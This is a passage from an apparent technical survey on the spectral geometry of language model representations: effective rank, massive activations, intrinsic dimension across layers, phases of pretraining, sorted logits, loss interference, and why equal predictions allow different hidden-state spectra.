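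The effective rank of the unembedding matrix can also change when the model's predictions don't, a problem similar to those Mason-Williams and colleagues raise. Doubling one of the final normalisation's learned weights and halving the matching column of the unembedding changes the singular values but leaves every prediction the same. Unless researchers first fold the normalisation weights into the matrix, as Xu does, its effective rank depends partly on how scale is divided between the two.

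The correlation between effective rank and loss may depend on model size. With the training settings held constant, it is close to zero for the models with 4 and 8 million parameters, around −0.24 for the three middle sizes, and −0.483 for the largest, at 75 million parameters. Only the last is statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues think the small models were more often trained with batches too large for them, which kept the rank high while performance suffered. With 18 models per size, the trend could be noise. It could also mean that the spectrum of the unembedding becomes more informative in models of the size people use, which are much larger than any in the study.

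## Spectra of hidden states across layers and during training

Several apparent disagreements about the spectra of hidden states arise because researchers used different input texts and recorded different vectors from the model.

### From texts to a spectrum

In a typical procedure, Li and colleagues run 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through a model. They keep one vector per text, the last layer's hidden state at the last token, because only that token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. They then subtract the average vector, compute the covariance matrix, and summarise its eigenvalues with an effective rank and a spectral exponent.

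When the matrix has one row per text, its spectrum describes how the model separates texts from each other. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also uses all the tokens of a single text as rows, so that the spectrum describes how the model separates the words within that text. Its measure, matrix-based entropy, is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of effective rank, computed without centring. This entropy rises with text length, as one would expect, since longer texts supply more rows.

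The number of rows affects every estimate of dimension. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out its effect on the participation ratio. For P rows and Q columns sampled from a much larger matrix, in which all rows have similar lengths and so do all columns,

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true ratio

A researcher who records a model's full width has no missing columns, so only the term for the rows matters. If the true ratio is 200, the estimate is about 112 from 256 texts and about 197 from 15,000. The bias arises because the calculation averages products over pairs of rows, including pairs of a row with itself. Chun and colleagues correct it by leaving out those pairs. Their corrected estimate stays level as the sample grows, including on a language model's activations.

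Small eigenvalues are especially sensitive to sample size. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, if 15,000 random vectors are drawn from a 4,096-dimensional distribution with equal variance in every direction, their covariance eigenvalues range from 0.23 to 2.32 times the true value, so a flat spectrum appears to fall tenfold. Li and colleagues say their measures need about 10,000 samples. When they varied the number and length of the texts for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the pattern over training stayed the same, so the shape of a measure's curve over training is more reliable than any single value on it.

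A single extreme eigenvalue makes the spectral exponent especially sensitive to the range of ranks used in the fit. For example, the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an exponent of 1. If the first is multiplied by 1,000, a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 3.2 over the first ten ranks and 1.3 over the first hundred. Starting the fit at the second rank gives 1 again.

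### When one direction holds most of the variance

Real hidden states often have a first eigenvalue this extreme. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of the variance that lies along the longest axis of the cloud halfway through the layers of ten models. It ranges from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The cause is massive activations, a few hidden-state entries of extreme size that occur on a small number of tokens, most often the first one in the text. They also distorted Wang's measurements of Qwen3-0.6B.

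Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to make the spectrum look low-dimensional. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let a be the average squared cosine between the first vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Then the largest singular value of the uncentred matrix satisfies

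σ₁² ≥ M + aR

σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections of the rows onto any single direction. For the first token's direction, this sum is M from the first token plus aR from the others, so σ₁² is at least M + aR. The top direction's share of the total is therefore at least (M + aR) / (M + R).

Suppose a text has 500 tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, about the size of the spikes that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured. The top direction then accounts for at least 99.95% of the total squared length. The effective rank computed from eigenvalues is at most 1.01, even if the other 499 vectors all point in different directions.

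Centring removes only about 0.2% of the outlier's contribution in this example, because a single row barely moves the average. It works much better when every row has the same extreme value, because the average then contains all of it. This difference also affects anisotropy, which is how unevenly a cloud is spread across directions. Researchers measure anisotropy by the top direction's share or by the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. If two vectors both have an entry of 100 in the same coordinate, and their other 1,023 entries are 1 or −1 with random signs, their cosine similarity is about 0.91. They look nearly parallel even though all but one of their coordinates are unrelated.

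Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first token reduces the longest axis's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, evidently because other positions also carry massive activations. A dominant axis also distorts any score that weights directions by variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a few learned directions. Those for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the longest axis.

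The same outliers occur alongside attention sinks. Attention weights must sum to one, and in many heads nearly all the weight falls on the first token, which is called an attention sink. Its value vector is close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing to the residual stream. In six models from five families, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's norm and the attention it receives change at about the depth where entropy drops. In Pythia-410M, these changes happen at layer 5 for every input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to a single layer, after which their direction stays stable.

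To test whether massive activations cause the compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama-3-8B. The entropy measure stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In models that build up massive activations in several stages, the compression disappears only when all of these contributions are removed. The experiment shows that a few numbers on one token produce most of the measured compression, but not that the model has discarded information about the other tokens.

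### Compression and expansion in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues used the hidden states of each layer as text embeddings for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average depending on the model. In Pythia, the entropy within a text also dips in the middle layers, and dips more in larger models. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers filter out noise while keeping what matters for the tasks.

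Skean and colleagues attribute the dip in entropy to left-to-right prediction. BERT, which sees the text on both sides of a word, keeps a high entropy throughout. An image model that predicts patches in sequence has a dip, while four other image models do not. Massive activations are a more specific explanation, and another of Skean and colleagues' results fits it well. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks show only mild compression, but the entropy falls sharply once the model adds them to the residual stream. A huge vector written by one block would stay in the residual stream without reappearing in the outputs of later blocks.

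Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They found that it peaks in the middle layers, where Skean and colleagues found a valley in their own measure. A curve that winds through a hundred perpendicular directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, though its effective rank may be close to 100.

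Cheng and colleagues' method estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows roughly as r to the power d, so the radius has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) to take in twice as many points. That factor is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. For each point, the method divides the distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour by the distance to its k-th, then finds the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. The result depends on k, because noise inflates the estimate at small scales and the curvature of the cloud distorts it at large ones. Cheng and colleagues tried a range of values for k and picked one where the estimate levelled off.

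One study estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states at the last token of 20-token passages, in five models with about 7 billion parameters each. The intrinsic dimension is in the tens, compared with a width of 4,096. In four of the models, it rises from about layer 6 or 7 and has mostly fallen again by layer 20 of 32, while in OPT-6.7B it peaks between layers 17 and 23. The peak is absent in an untrained model, and the dimension stays low when the trained models read shuffled text, which supports a link between the peak and language.

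The valley and the peak can both be real because the two groups measure different things. Cheng and colleagues use only last tokens, which excludes the first token's enormous vector, and a distant outlier would barely affect a measure based on near neighbours anyway. Skean and colleagues include every token and weight directions by their squared size, so that vector can strongly affect their measure. Both groups find that middle layers are good for classification, but Skean and colleagues associate this with few dimensions and Cheng and colleagues with many. The classification result is therefore better supported than either geometric explanation.

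Differences between layers also depend on neighbourhood size. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) tests how well linguistic features predict local geometry in neighbourhoods of 10 to 3,000 points. The predictions usually improve as the neighbourhoods grow. Intermediate layers generally give the best results, but some late layers of Pythia match or surpass them in the largest neighbourhoods.

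The effective rank of each layer also doesn't show which tokens the model relates to each other. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compares effective rank with maps of the covariance between pairs of tokens. The two methods put the point of greatest compression within one sampled depth of each other on 96.84% of prompts. But a classifier of task type scored 83.3% with four features of the covariance maps and 31.3%, or chance level, with four features of hidden-state rank.

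Cheng and colleagues also found that, across 15 combinations of model and text collection, average next-token prediction loss tended to be lower when the peak began earlier in the network (rank correlation 0.65). Loss was less strongly correlated with the peak's height (−0.46), and that correlation was not significant at the 5% level. The 15 points come from only five models, so they are not independent, and OPT's late peak may account for much of the 0.65 correlation.

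Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues provide better evidence on whether middle layers are organised for prediction, because they tested the same questions in two ways. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states does best between 25% and 75% of the way through the model. They also applied the model's unembedding to intermediate hidden states, a technique called the logit lens. With this method, the larger models' accuracy stays flat until about halfway and then climbs until the last layers. On ordinary text, the logit lens's perplexity falls from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end.

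So information about the answer can be decoded well before it lies along directions that the unembedding can use. One could not have inferred this from the low entropy of the middle layers.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked the last layer's spectrum during pretraining in Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 models (1 and 7 billion parameters). The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank changed direction.

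During the first phase, "warmup", the learning rate rises and the representations collapse onto a few directions. Checkpoints from this phase produce repetitive text mostly unrelated to the prompt. Next, in the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective rank grows two- to threefold and the spectral exponent falls. In the "compression-seeking" phase, the rank then declines and the exponent rises as variance concentrates along the leading directions. The phases also appear in intermediate layers and with other text collections. The OLMo-2 7B model shows signs of further expansion and compression late in training, so the sequence may continue past these three phases.

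Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with simple word statistics to connect the phases with behaviour. Their reference model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts from what followed it there. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, 72% of these runs are at most four tokens long. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the reference model and Pythia assign to the answers. The score rises during the expansion phase, peaks near the end of that phase, and then levels off or falls slightly.

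Accuracy on SciQ, the multiple-choice science test, improves through both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rises suddenly at about the time the memorisation score levels off, so most of the gain comes during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns short-range statistics first and long-range dependencies later. The claim about long-range dependencies is an interpretation, because answering trivia also requires knowing the facts, which may take the model longer to learn.

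Within each run, SciQ accuracy correlates negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89 depending on the model. These correlations have the same weakness as Wilson and colleagues' curves, because accuracy and effective rank both drift with training time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are primarily correlational.

They did carry out one intervention. After finding the principal axes of the hidden states, they either removed the widest ones or kept only those, and measured SciQ accuracy:

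| Model | Unchanged | Widest 10 removed | Only widest 10 kept | Only widest 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Guessing among the four options would give 0.25. The poor results in the last two columns are expected, since keeping only 10 or 50 axes discards nearly all the others. The second column is more informative because it shows that the directions in which hidden states differ most are unnecessary for choosing the answer. Li and colleagues take the table as support for measures that use the whole spectrum. But it also shows a weakness in their own measure, because an effective rank computed from eigenvalues gives the most weight to these unnecessary directions.

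### A proposed cause

Li and colleagues explain the phases with a small model they could analyse mathematically. A linear map turns each input into a feature vector, an unembedding turns that vector into logits, and gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy loss. For each example, the gradient depends on the prediction error, which is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent moves the features along the unembedding's rows, and the rows along the features, in proportion to these errors.

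Because the two updates mirror each other, features and unembedding that start out balanced stay balanced, with the same directions in feature space and the same singular values. Each singular value then changes at a rate

dσ/dt = g · σ

where g depends on the current errors along that direction. Large singular values tend to grow faster than small ones, much as compound interest favours the larger account. Common tokens contribute more errors and so determine the early directions. Once the model predicts these tokens confidently, the rare ones begin to separate. If there are too few dimensions to give them new directions, they reuse the dominant ones, and the effective rank falls.

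In this small model, compression requires both unequal token frequencies and too few feature dimensions. With equally common classes, the effective rank only grows. It also only grows when the model has three feature dimensions for four classes, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities and three dimensions are enough to represent them. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removes the compression.

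Language models meet both conditions: their vocabularies are many times larger than their widths, and a few tokens are very common. The explanation is plausible, but the small model has no attention and no layers, and it assumes that learning one example never changes the features of another. Nobody has shown that removing either condition from a real language model eliminates its compression phase. This could be tested at small scale, for instance by training on artificial text in which all tokens are equally frequent.

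### Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues then measured effective rank in Tülu 3.1, a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters that went through three kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to raise the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards rewards the model's own answers when they pass a check, such as having the correct solution to a mathematics problem. The effective rank rises during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and falls during reinforcement learning.

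Li and colleagues also examined what might accompany the increase in effective rank during supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B from many pretraining checkpoints on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. Starting from later checkpoints lowered the loss on similar dialogues, but the loss on chats from another dataset levelled off or rose slightly. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on the second dataset and had another language model compare the two versions' answers. With longer pretraining, the win rate of the version trained on Anthropic's dialogues fell from 14% to 9%. Li and colleagues infer that models with a higher effective rank are more sensitive to the fine-tuning data. But the later checkpoints had also seen much more text, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of higher rank.

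For reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues sampled many answers per problem on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. After 2,400 training steps, the model solves more problems than the starting model when each gets 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each gets 256. Training has apparently made good answers more likely while reducing the variety of approaches. A falling effective rank is consistent with this loss of variety, but the evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, and they did not test whether preventing the fall would preserve the variety.

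### Comparing checkpoints and comparing finished models

Effective rank follows learning closely within a training run, but it doesn't seem to help rank finished models. Kulkarni and colleagues found that, across their 108 small models, the effective rank of the final hidden states varies little and does not account for differences in performance.

Li and colleagues describe how the rank changes during training, and Kulkarni and colleagues compare its values at the end. The two findings are compatible, because a rank that rises and then falls takes the same value at two points in training, and the loss is lower at the later one. We therefore can't judge how good a model is from a single measurement, even if every model goes through the same phases.

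The choice of formula probably also contributes to the difference, because Kulkarni and colleagues compute effective rank from singular values and Li and colleagues compute it from eigenvalues. If 768 eigenvalues follow a power law and the exponent increases from 1 to 1.5, the eigenvalue version falls from 152 to 18, while the singular-value version falls only from 608 to 372. Kulkarni and colleagues' models are also much smaller than most of those that Li and colleagues followed.

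Effective rank is therefore better suited to monitoring one run than to choosing between several.

### Sorted logits

The logits have a spectrum of a different kind. In October 2026, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, took the logits a model produces for a single context and sorted them from highest to lowest. If z(r) is the logit at rank r, then approximately

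z(r) = μ − α log r

where μ and the slope α vary between contexts. They fitted this line to the top 2,000 logits of ten models from four families, using passages from ten books. It explains about 99% of the variance on average in every model.

Much of this good fit comes from sorting a long list of numbers rather than from anything the models learned. Narashiman and colleagues applied the same procedure to random numbers. Samples from a normal distribution fit equally well, at about 99%, and samples from an exponential distribution reach 97%. Untrained Pythia models also produce approximately straight lines.

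During training, the slope α rises from about 0.2 in an untrained model to between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained ones. Most of the change occurs early, and the new shape is clear after 512 steps. Under this law, the probability of the token at rank r is proportional to r^(−α), so the top token is about 2.5 times as likely as the hundredth when the slope is 0.2, and 1,000 times as likely when it is 1.5.

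The slope partly reflects the scale of the logits. Doubling all the logits doubles the slope without changing how good the fit is, so any model that becomes more confident by enlarging its logits will have a steeper line. Scale is probably not the whole explanation, because the slopes of trained models stay stable as the number of fitted ranks changes, while those of the random samples depend on the distribution.

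Within trained models, contexts with a steeper slope have somewhat less uncertain predictions (correlation −0.33 with the entropy of the next-token distribution) and slightly lower loss (−0.21), so the slope accounts for only about 4% of the variation in loss across contexts. Sorting also discards the tokens' identities, so a model could have the same slope while giving its highest logit to the wrong token every time.

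## What the loss curve records and what it leaves out

The cross-entropy loss is the most direct measure of prediction because, unlike a list of sorted logits, it depends on which token gets the high score. It reduces each checkpoint to one number, the average loss over the tokens in a test set. That average can stay nearly constant while the model changes a great deal, and even the full list of per-token losses doesn't determine how the hidden states are arranged.

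### Changes that cancel in the average

Suppose that between two checkpoints the loss falls by 0.5 on half the tokens and rises by 0.45 on the other half. The average falls by only 0.025, although a typical token's loss has changed by almost 0.5. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measure this cancellation with

interference = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

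where Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on token i. Interference is 0 when every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 when the changes cancel completely. In the example it is 0.95.

Mircea and colleagues used the measure to explain why loss curves fall steeply at first and then abruptly slow down. They trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t. During the slowdown, interference rises from 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of the change in a token's loss shrinks from 0.75 to 0.5. The change in average loss equals this average size multiplied by (1 − interference), so the rise in interference reduces it tenfold and the smaller token changes reduce it by a further factor of 1.5.

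This accounting doesn't identify what is cancelling. The model could be getting better at one skill and worse at another, or the per-token losses could be fluctuating as the weights change. Mircea and colleagues found less interference over longer intervals, which suggests that some of it is short-lived fluctuation. The shape of the curve is also ambiguous. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) point out in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* that similar learning curves can come from too little data, a restricted representation or incomplete optimisation.

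Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for specific skills behind a smooth average. If a model learns many skills suddenly but at different times, the sum of the sudden drops can be a smooth curve. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and also by direction in weight space. When a training step moves the weights by Δθ, the loss on example x changes by approximately

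ΔL(x) ≈ Σ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ)

where the sum runs over perpendicular directions b in weight space. Each term is the part of the change that comes from moving along one direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions in which the loss curves sharply and add a correction for that curvature. Summing the terms over training gives each example one curve per direction, and they then group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

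The researchers tested the method on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the previous column, and the question was whether any method would group those digits together without being given any information about carrying.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a breakthrough after the average loss flattens |
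|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss change due to each single weight | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

About half the digits in random sums involve a carry, so the first two methods do no better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA because it groups the examples separately for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce one nearly pure group. But the second direction alone gives a group with 90% carries.

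In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions studied had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One direction shows the cancellation directly, because along it the losses on appositives (as in "Paris, the capital of France") and on noun phrases that only resemble them, such as list items, move opposite ways. Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the descriptions by hand after looking at typical examples, so the match between groups and skills is partly a matter of judgement. The method also needs many checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and they have tried it only on small models.

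Splitting the loss shows which tokens improved but shows little about geometry. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with six optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. Runs of the same model size shared their initial weights and training data. After 2,000 steps, the gaps between the validation losses of the 124-million-parameter models stay nearly constant across batches of text. With those gaps removed, the other models' losses agree with those of the model trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, at above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the models' weights and hidden states have low similarity.

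Some of that agreement is expected, because certain texts are harder for any model and averaging over a batch can hide differences between individual tokens. But training on data from another source can break the agreement. The profile of losses seems to depend mainly on the data, and models can reach nearly the same profile with quite different hidden states.

### Why equal predictions allow different spectra

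Let W be the unembedding and h the normalised hidden state, so that the logits are Wh. For any invertible matrix A,

(W A⁻¹)(A h) = W h

Replacing a model's hidden states h with Ah and its output matrix W with WA⁻¹ leaves its logits, probabilities and loss unchanged on every text, but changes the covariance of the hidden states from C to A C Aᵀ.

In this example, A = diag(10, 1) stretches the first coordinate tenfold. The original cloud has two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and the vocabulary has two tokens with unembedding rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

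| | Original | After A |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | (2, 3) | (20, 3) |
| Its two logits | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Covariance eigenvalues | 1 and 1 | 100 and 1 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Singular values of the unembedding | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.1 |
| Share of variance along the difference between the unembedding rows | 0.50 | 0.02 |

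The last row is a simple measure of readout alignment. It drops from the value expected for a random direction to far below it, although every prediction is unchanged. Readout alignment can therefore fall during training, as it sometimes does, while the loss improves.

If the cloud has some variance in every direction, A can be chosen to produce any spectrum with no zeros. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) makes the variance equal in every direction, and a second matrix can then stretch the cloud to give the chosen spectrum. A cannot change how many directions have non-zero variance. It also cannot change what an unrestricted linear probe can decode, because the probe can absorb A⁻¹ just as the unembedding does. It can change readout alignment, which depends on distances.

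Trained transformers have less freedom than this, partly because of the final normalisation. Its effect depends on where researchers record the hidden states. After RMSNorm and its learned weights, the stretch diag(10, 1) can still leave the predictions unchanged, because rescaling the unembedding's columns can offset a change in those weights. Before RMSNorm, the same stretch changes the predictions, because it lengthens some vectors more than others and the normalisation then shrinks them by different amounts. Even with the compensating unembedding WA⁻¹, the logits shrink by a factor of about 6 for the vector (3, 4) and about 8 for (4, 3), and no single unembedding can undo both.

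The only linear changes that can still be applied to all vectors are rotations and uniform rescaling, which don't change the shape of the spectrum. But normalisation also adds a freedom, because the length of a last-layer vector before RMSNorm has almost no effect on the prediction. A few very long vectors can therefore dominate the covariance while barely changing the logits. Models that use one matrix for embedding and unembedding are more constrained, since any change to the output matrix also changes the input embeddings.

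Weight decay limits the freedom in a different way, by favouring small weights. In a linear model where one matrix produces a two-dimensional hidden state and another reads it, the squared entries of the two matrices sum to 4 if both are the identity. After the stretch by diag(10, 1), the sum is about 102, so weight decay would push the model back towards the unstretched version. In this model it leaves only rotations free. The effect is less simple in a transformer, where many layers write to the hidden state and training recipes often exempt the normalisation weights from decay.

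The optimiser matters because two models with identical predictions, and so the same loss, can learn differently from the next step on. A gradient step changes each row of the unembedding in proportion to the hidden state. If the first coordinate of the hidden state is ten times larger in one model, the update along it is also ten times larger. The next hidden state multiplies that update by ten again, so learning through that coordinate is 100 times faster.

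Optimisers also differ in how they treat directions. Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of its gradients, whereas Muon makes a matrix update about the same size in all its singular directions. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that different optimisers consistently lead to different weights and regularise activations in different ways. The training objective also matters. In *NITP* (2026), ordinary next-token training concentrates the last layer's hidden states in a small subspace, while adding an objective on those states keeps their effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, substantially higher.

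Some structure survives a change of optimiser. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares AdamW, a version of Adam, with Muon on a 300-million-parameter transformer and two recurrent networks. The models' representations of numbers have nearly identical Fourier spectra, which measure how strongly a pattern repeats at each period. But how well probes decode the numbers depends on the optimiser and the architecture, so similar spectra don't guarantee equally usable information.

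### Output distributions that are close but not equal

When two models agree exactly, their final hidden states can differ by almost nothing except multiplication by A. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about this case. If two models of the same width assign the same probabilities to every output for every input, and their vectors use all the dimensions, a single invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers.

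Real models never have identical output distributions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence guarantees much less about their representations than an exact match does. In their construction, hidden states form clusters, one around each label's unembedding vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, so labels that were neighbours in the first model are far apart in the second. Lengthening all the unembedding vectors makes both models almost certain of the same label for each input, with the probabilities of the other labels shrinking towards zero. The models still rank different labels second, but this hardly affects the KL divergence.

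As the length of the unembedding vectors rises from 3 to 18, the divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the hidden states do not become more alike. Their mean canonical correlation, a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps, stays at or below 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The "truck" cluster lies between "automobile" and "ship" in one classifier and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. Their test losses are 1.19 and 1.18, and the canonical correlation between their representations is 0.55. This is good evidence that models with nearly equal loss can have different geometry. It is weaker evidence that models with close output distributions can, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers is above 1.1. Both classifiers also have only two-dimensional representations,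 which limits how many neighbours a cluster can have.

Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and often only a few are plausible next. Two models could agree closely on those few and still arrange the rest differently. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance, between log-probabilities, that gives unlikely tokens more weight. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of suitably transformed representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the width and a dissimilarity of 0 means a perfect match. For a width of 4,096, this bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00012. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks tended to learn closer distributions and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to guarantee that similarity.

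The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proves a related guarantee for differences between models' logits. KL divergence also limits those differences when no probability is close to zero, but too loosely to be useful in practice. This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, because a student that matches only the teacher's probabilities may predict equally well but lose concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. On synthetic and image data, students that matched the teacher's logits kept more of these concepts.

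### Batch size and activation spectra at equal loss

Models can also reach the same average loss with different predictions, and usually do when researchers compare training runs. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained a series of 12-layer models, most of which added one modification to the previous model. They varied the batch size and tuned the learning rate for each one. Among runs of the same design that reached the same validation loss, activation spectra differed systematically with batch size.

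They then tested whether the spectrum early in training could predict how many tokens a run would need to reach a target loss. They measured the spectral exponent of the hidden-state covariance, fitted to the eigenvalues in a middle range of ranks, which they call the tail. Among runs with the same model design, those with a flatter tail early on usually needed fewer tokens.

| Layers | Batch sizes per ranking | Ranks fitted | Mean rank correlation within a design |
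|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 100–200 | 0.97 |
| 36 | 4 | 200–400 | 0.95, together with 48 layers |
| 48 | 4 | 400–800 | 0.95, together with 36 layers |

These correlations come from very short rankings. Four runs fall into a perfect order by chance once in 24 times, and picking the best of three independent ranges would raise that to about one in eight. Similar results from several designs add some support, but the designs share most of their parts and so aren't independent tests.

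A reasonable explanation for the shift in the fitted range is that larger models have learned more directions, so the unlearned part of the spectrum starts at a higher rank. Liu and colleagues chose the range on the smallest models and moved it to higher ranks for larger ones, but they acknowledge that they have no automatic way of finding it. Anyone who used the exponent on a new architecture would have to calibrate it first.

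For the 12-layer models, the correlation tends to peak about 20% of the way through training. It is strongly negative before then in three designs, and falls back towards 0.5 afterwards in three others.

Three runs of one design, with the same batch size but different random seeds, have almost identical spectra, which supports the claim that batch size changes the spectrum. The differences between batch sizes also persist with Adam, although they are larger with Muon. In three 36-layer designs, the last layer measured has the strongest positive correlation with the number of tokens needed, while earlier layers have weak or inconsistent correlations. This supports using the last layer, but the forecast does not hold at every depth.

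These results don't separate the exponent from simpler signs of progress. As in Kulkarni and colleagues' models, smaller batches mean more weight updates for the same number of tokens, here up to 32 times as many, and the spectrum may partly reflect those extra updates. The loss at the same early point could also rank the runs and takes less computation to measure, but the reported correlations don't show how much information the exponent adds to the loss.

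Liu and colleagues explain the forecast with a task from modular arithmetic. The model sees a sequence that moves around a cycle in equal steps, such as 3, 8, 1, 6 on a clock face, and has to predict the next number, 11. The task breaks down into Fourier modes, which are waves that fit a whole number of times around the cycle. In a simplified linear model, each mode r grows independently towards its target βᵣ at its own speed κᵣ:

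aᵣ(t) = βᵣ (1 − exp(−κᵣ t))

The loss is half the sum of the squared errors (βᵣ − aᵣ)², while the eigenvalues of the activation covariance are the values aᵣ². Suppose two modes each have a target of 1. One run has learned both halfway, so its loss is 0.25 and both eigenvalues are 0.25. Another run has reached 0.9 on the first mode and 0.3 on the second. Its loss is also 0.25, but its eigenvalues are 0.81 and 0.09, so its effective rank is 1.38 instead of 2.

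The same model explains why a flatter tail could predict faster learning. If the speeds fall with rank as r^(−q) and the squared targets as r^(−p), the modes the model has barely begun to learn have a spectral exponent of p + 2q. A steep tail then means the model will learn the remaining modes slowly. If two runs have made equal progress on some early mode but their tail exponents differ by 1, the run with the steeper tail takes about 3.2 times as long to learn all the modes up to ten times that rank.

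This conclusion depends on the assumptions that every mode in the tail matters for the task and that the speeds follow a power law. The linear model also uses squared error and has no attention. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on the same kind of task with five batch sizes, and its tail at about 20% of training ranked the runs perfectly. This is encouraging, but it is another ranking of only a few runs.

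Like any measure computed from a spectrum alone, the exponent cannot establish readout alignment, however well it forecasts training speed.

### How much geometry adds to the loss

Shivagunde and colleagues studied models with similar losses but different training methods. At 60, 130 and 350 million parameters, they compared ordinary training with five low-rank pretraining methods, which save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer directions. At the largest size, ordinary training reaches a perplexity of 19.43, while two of the low-rank methods, CoLA and GaLore, reach 19.58 and 19.87. Their losses differ from that of ordinary training by less than 0.03.

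Measuring the loss along a straight line through weight space from one model to another tests whether the methods found similar solutions. Between models trained with different methods, the loss rises roughly 2 to 8 above the average of the two ends, and this barrier grows during training. The test excludes CoLA because its weights cannot be written in the same form, but CoLA's hidden states have a cosine similarity near zero with those of the ordinary model at every layer.

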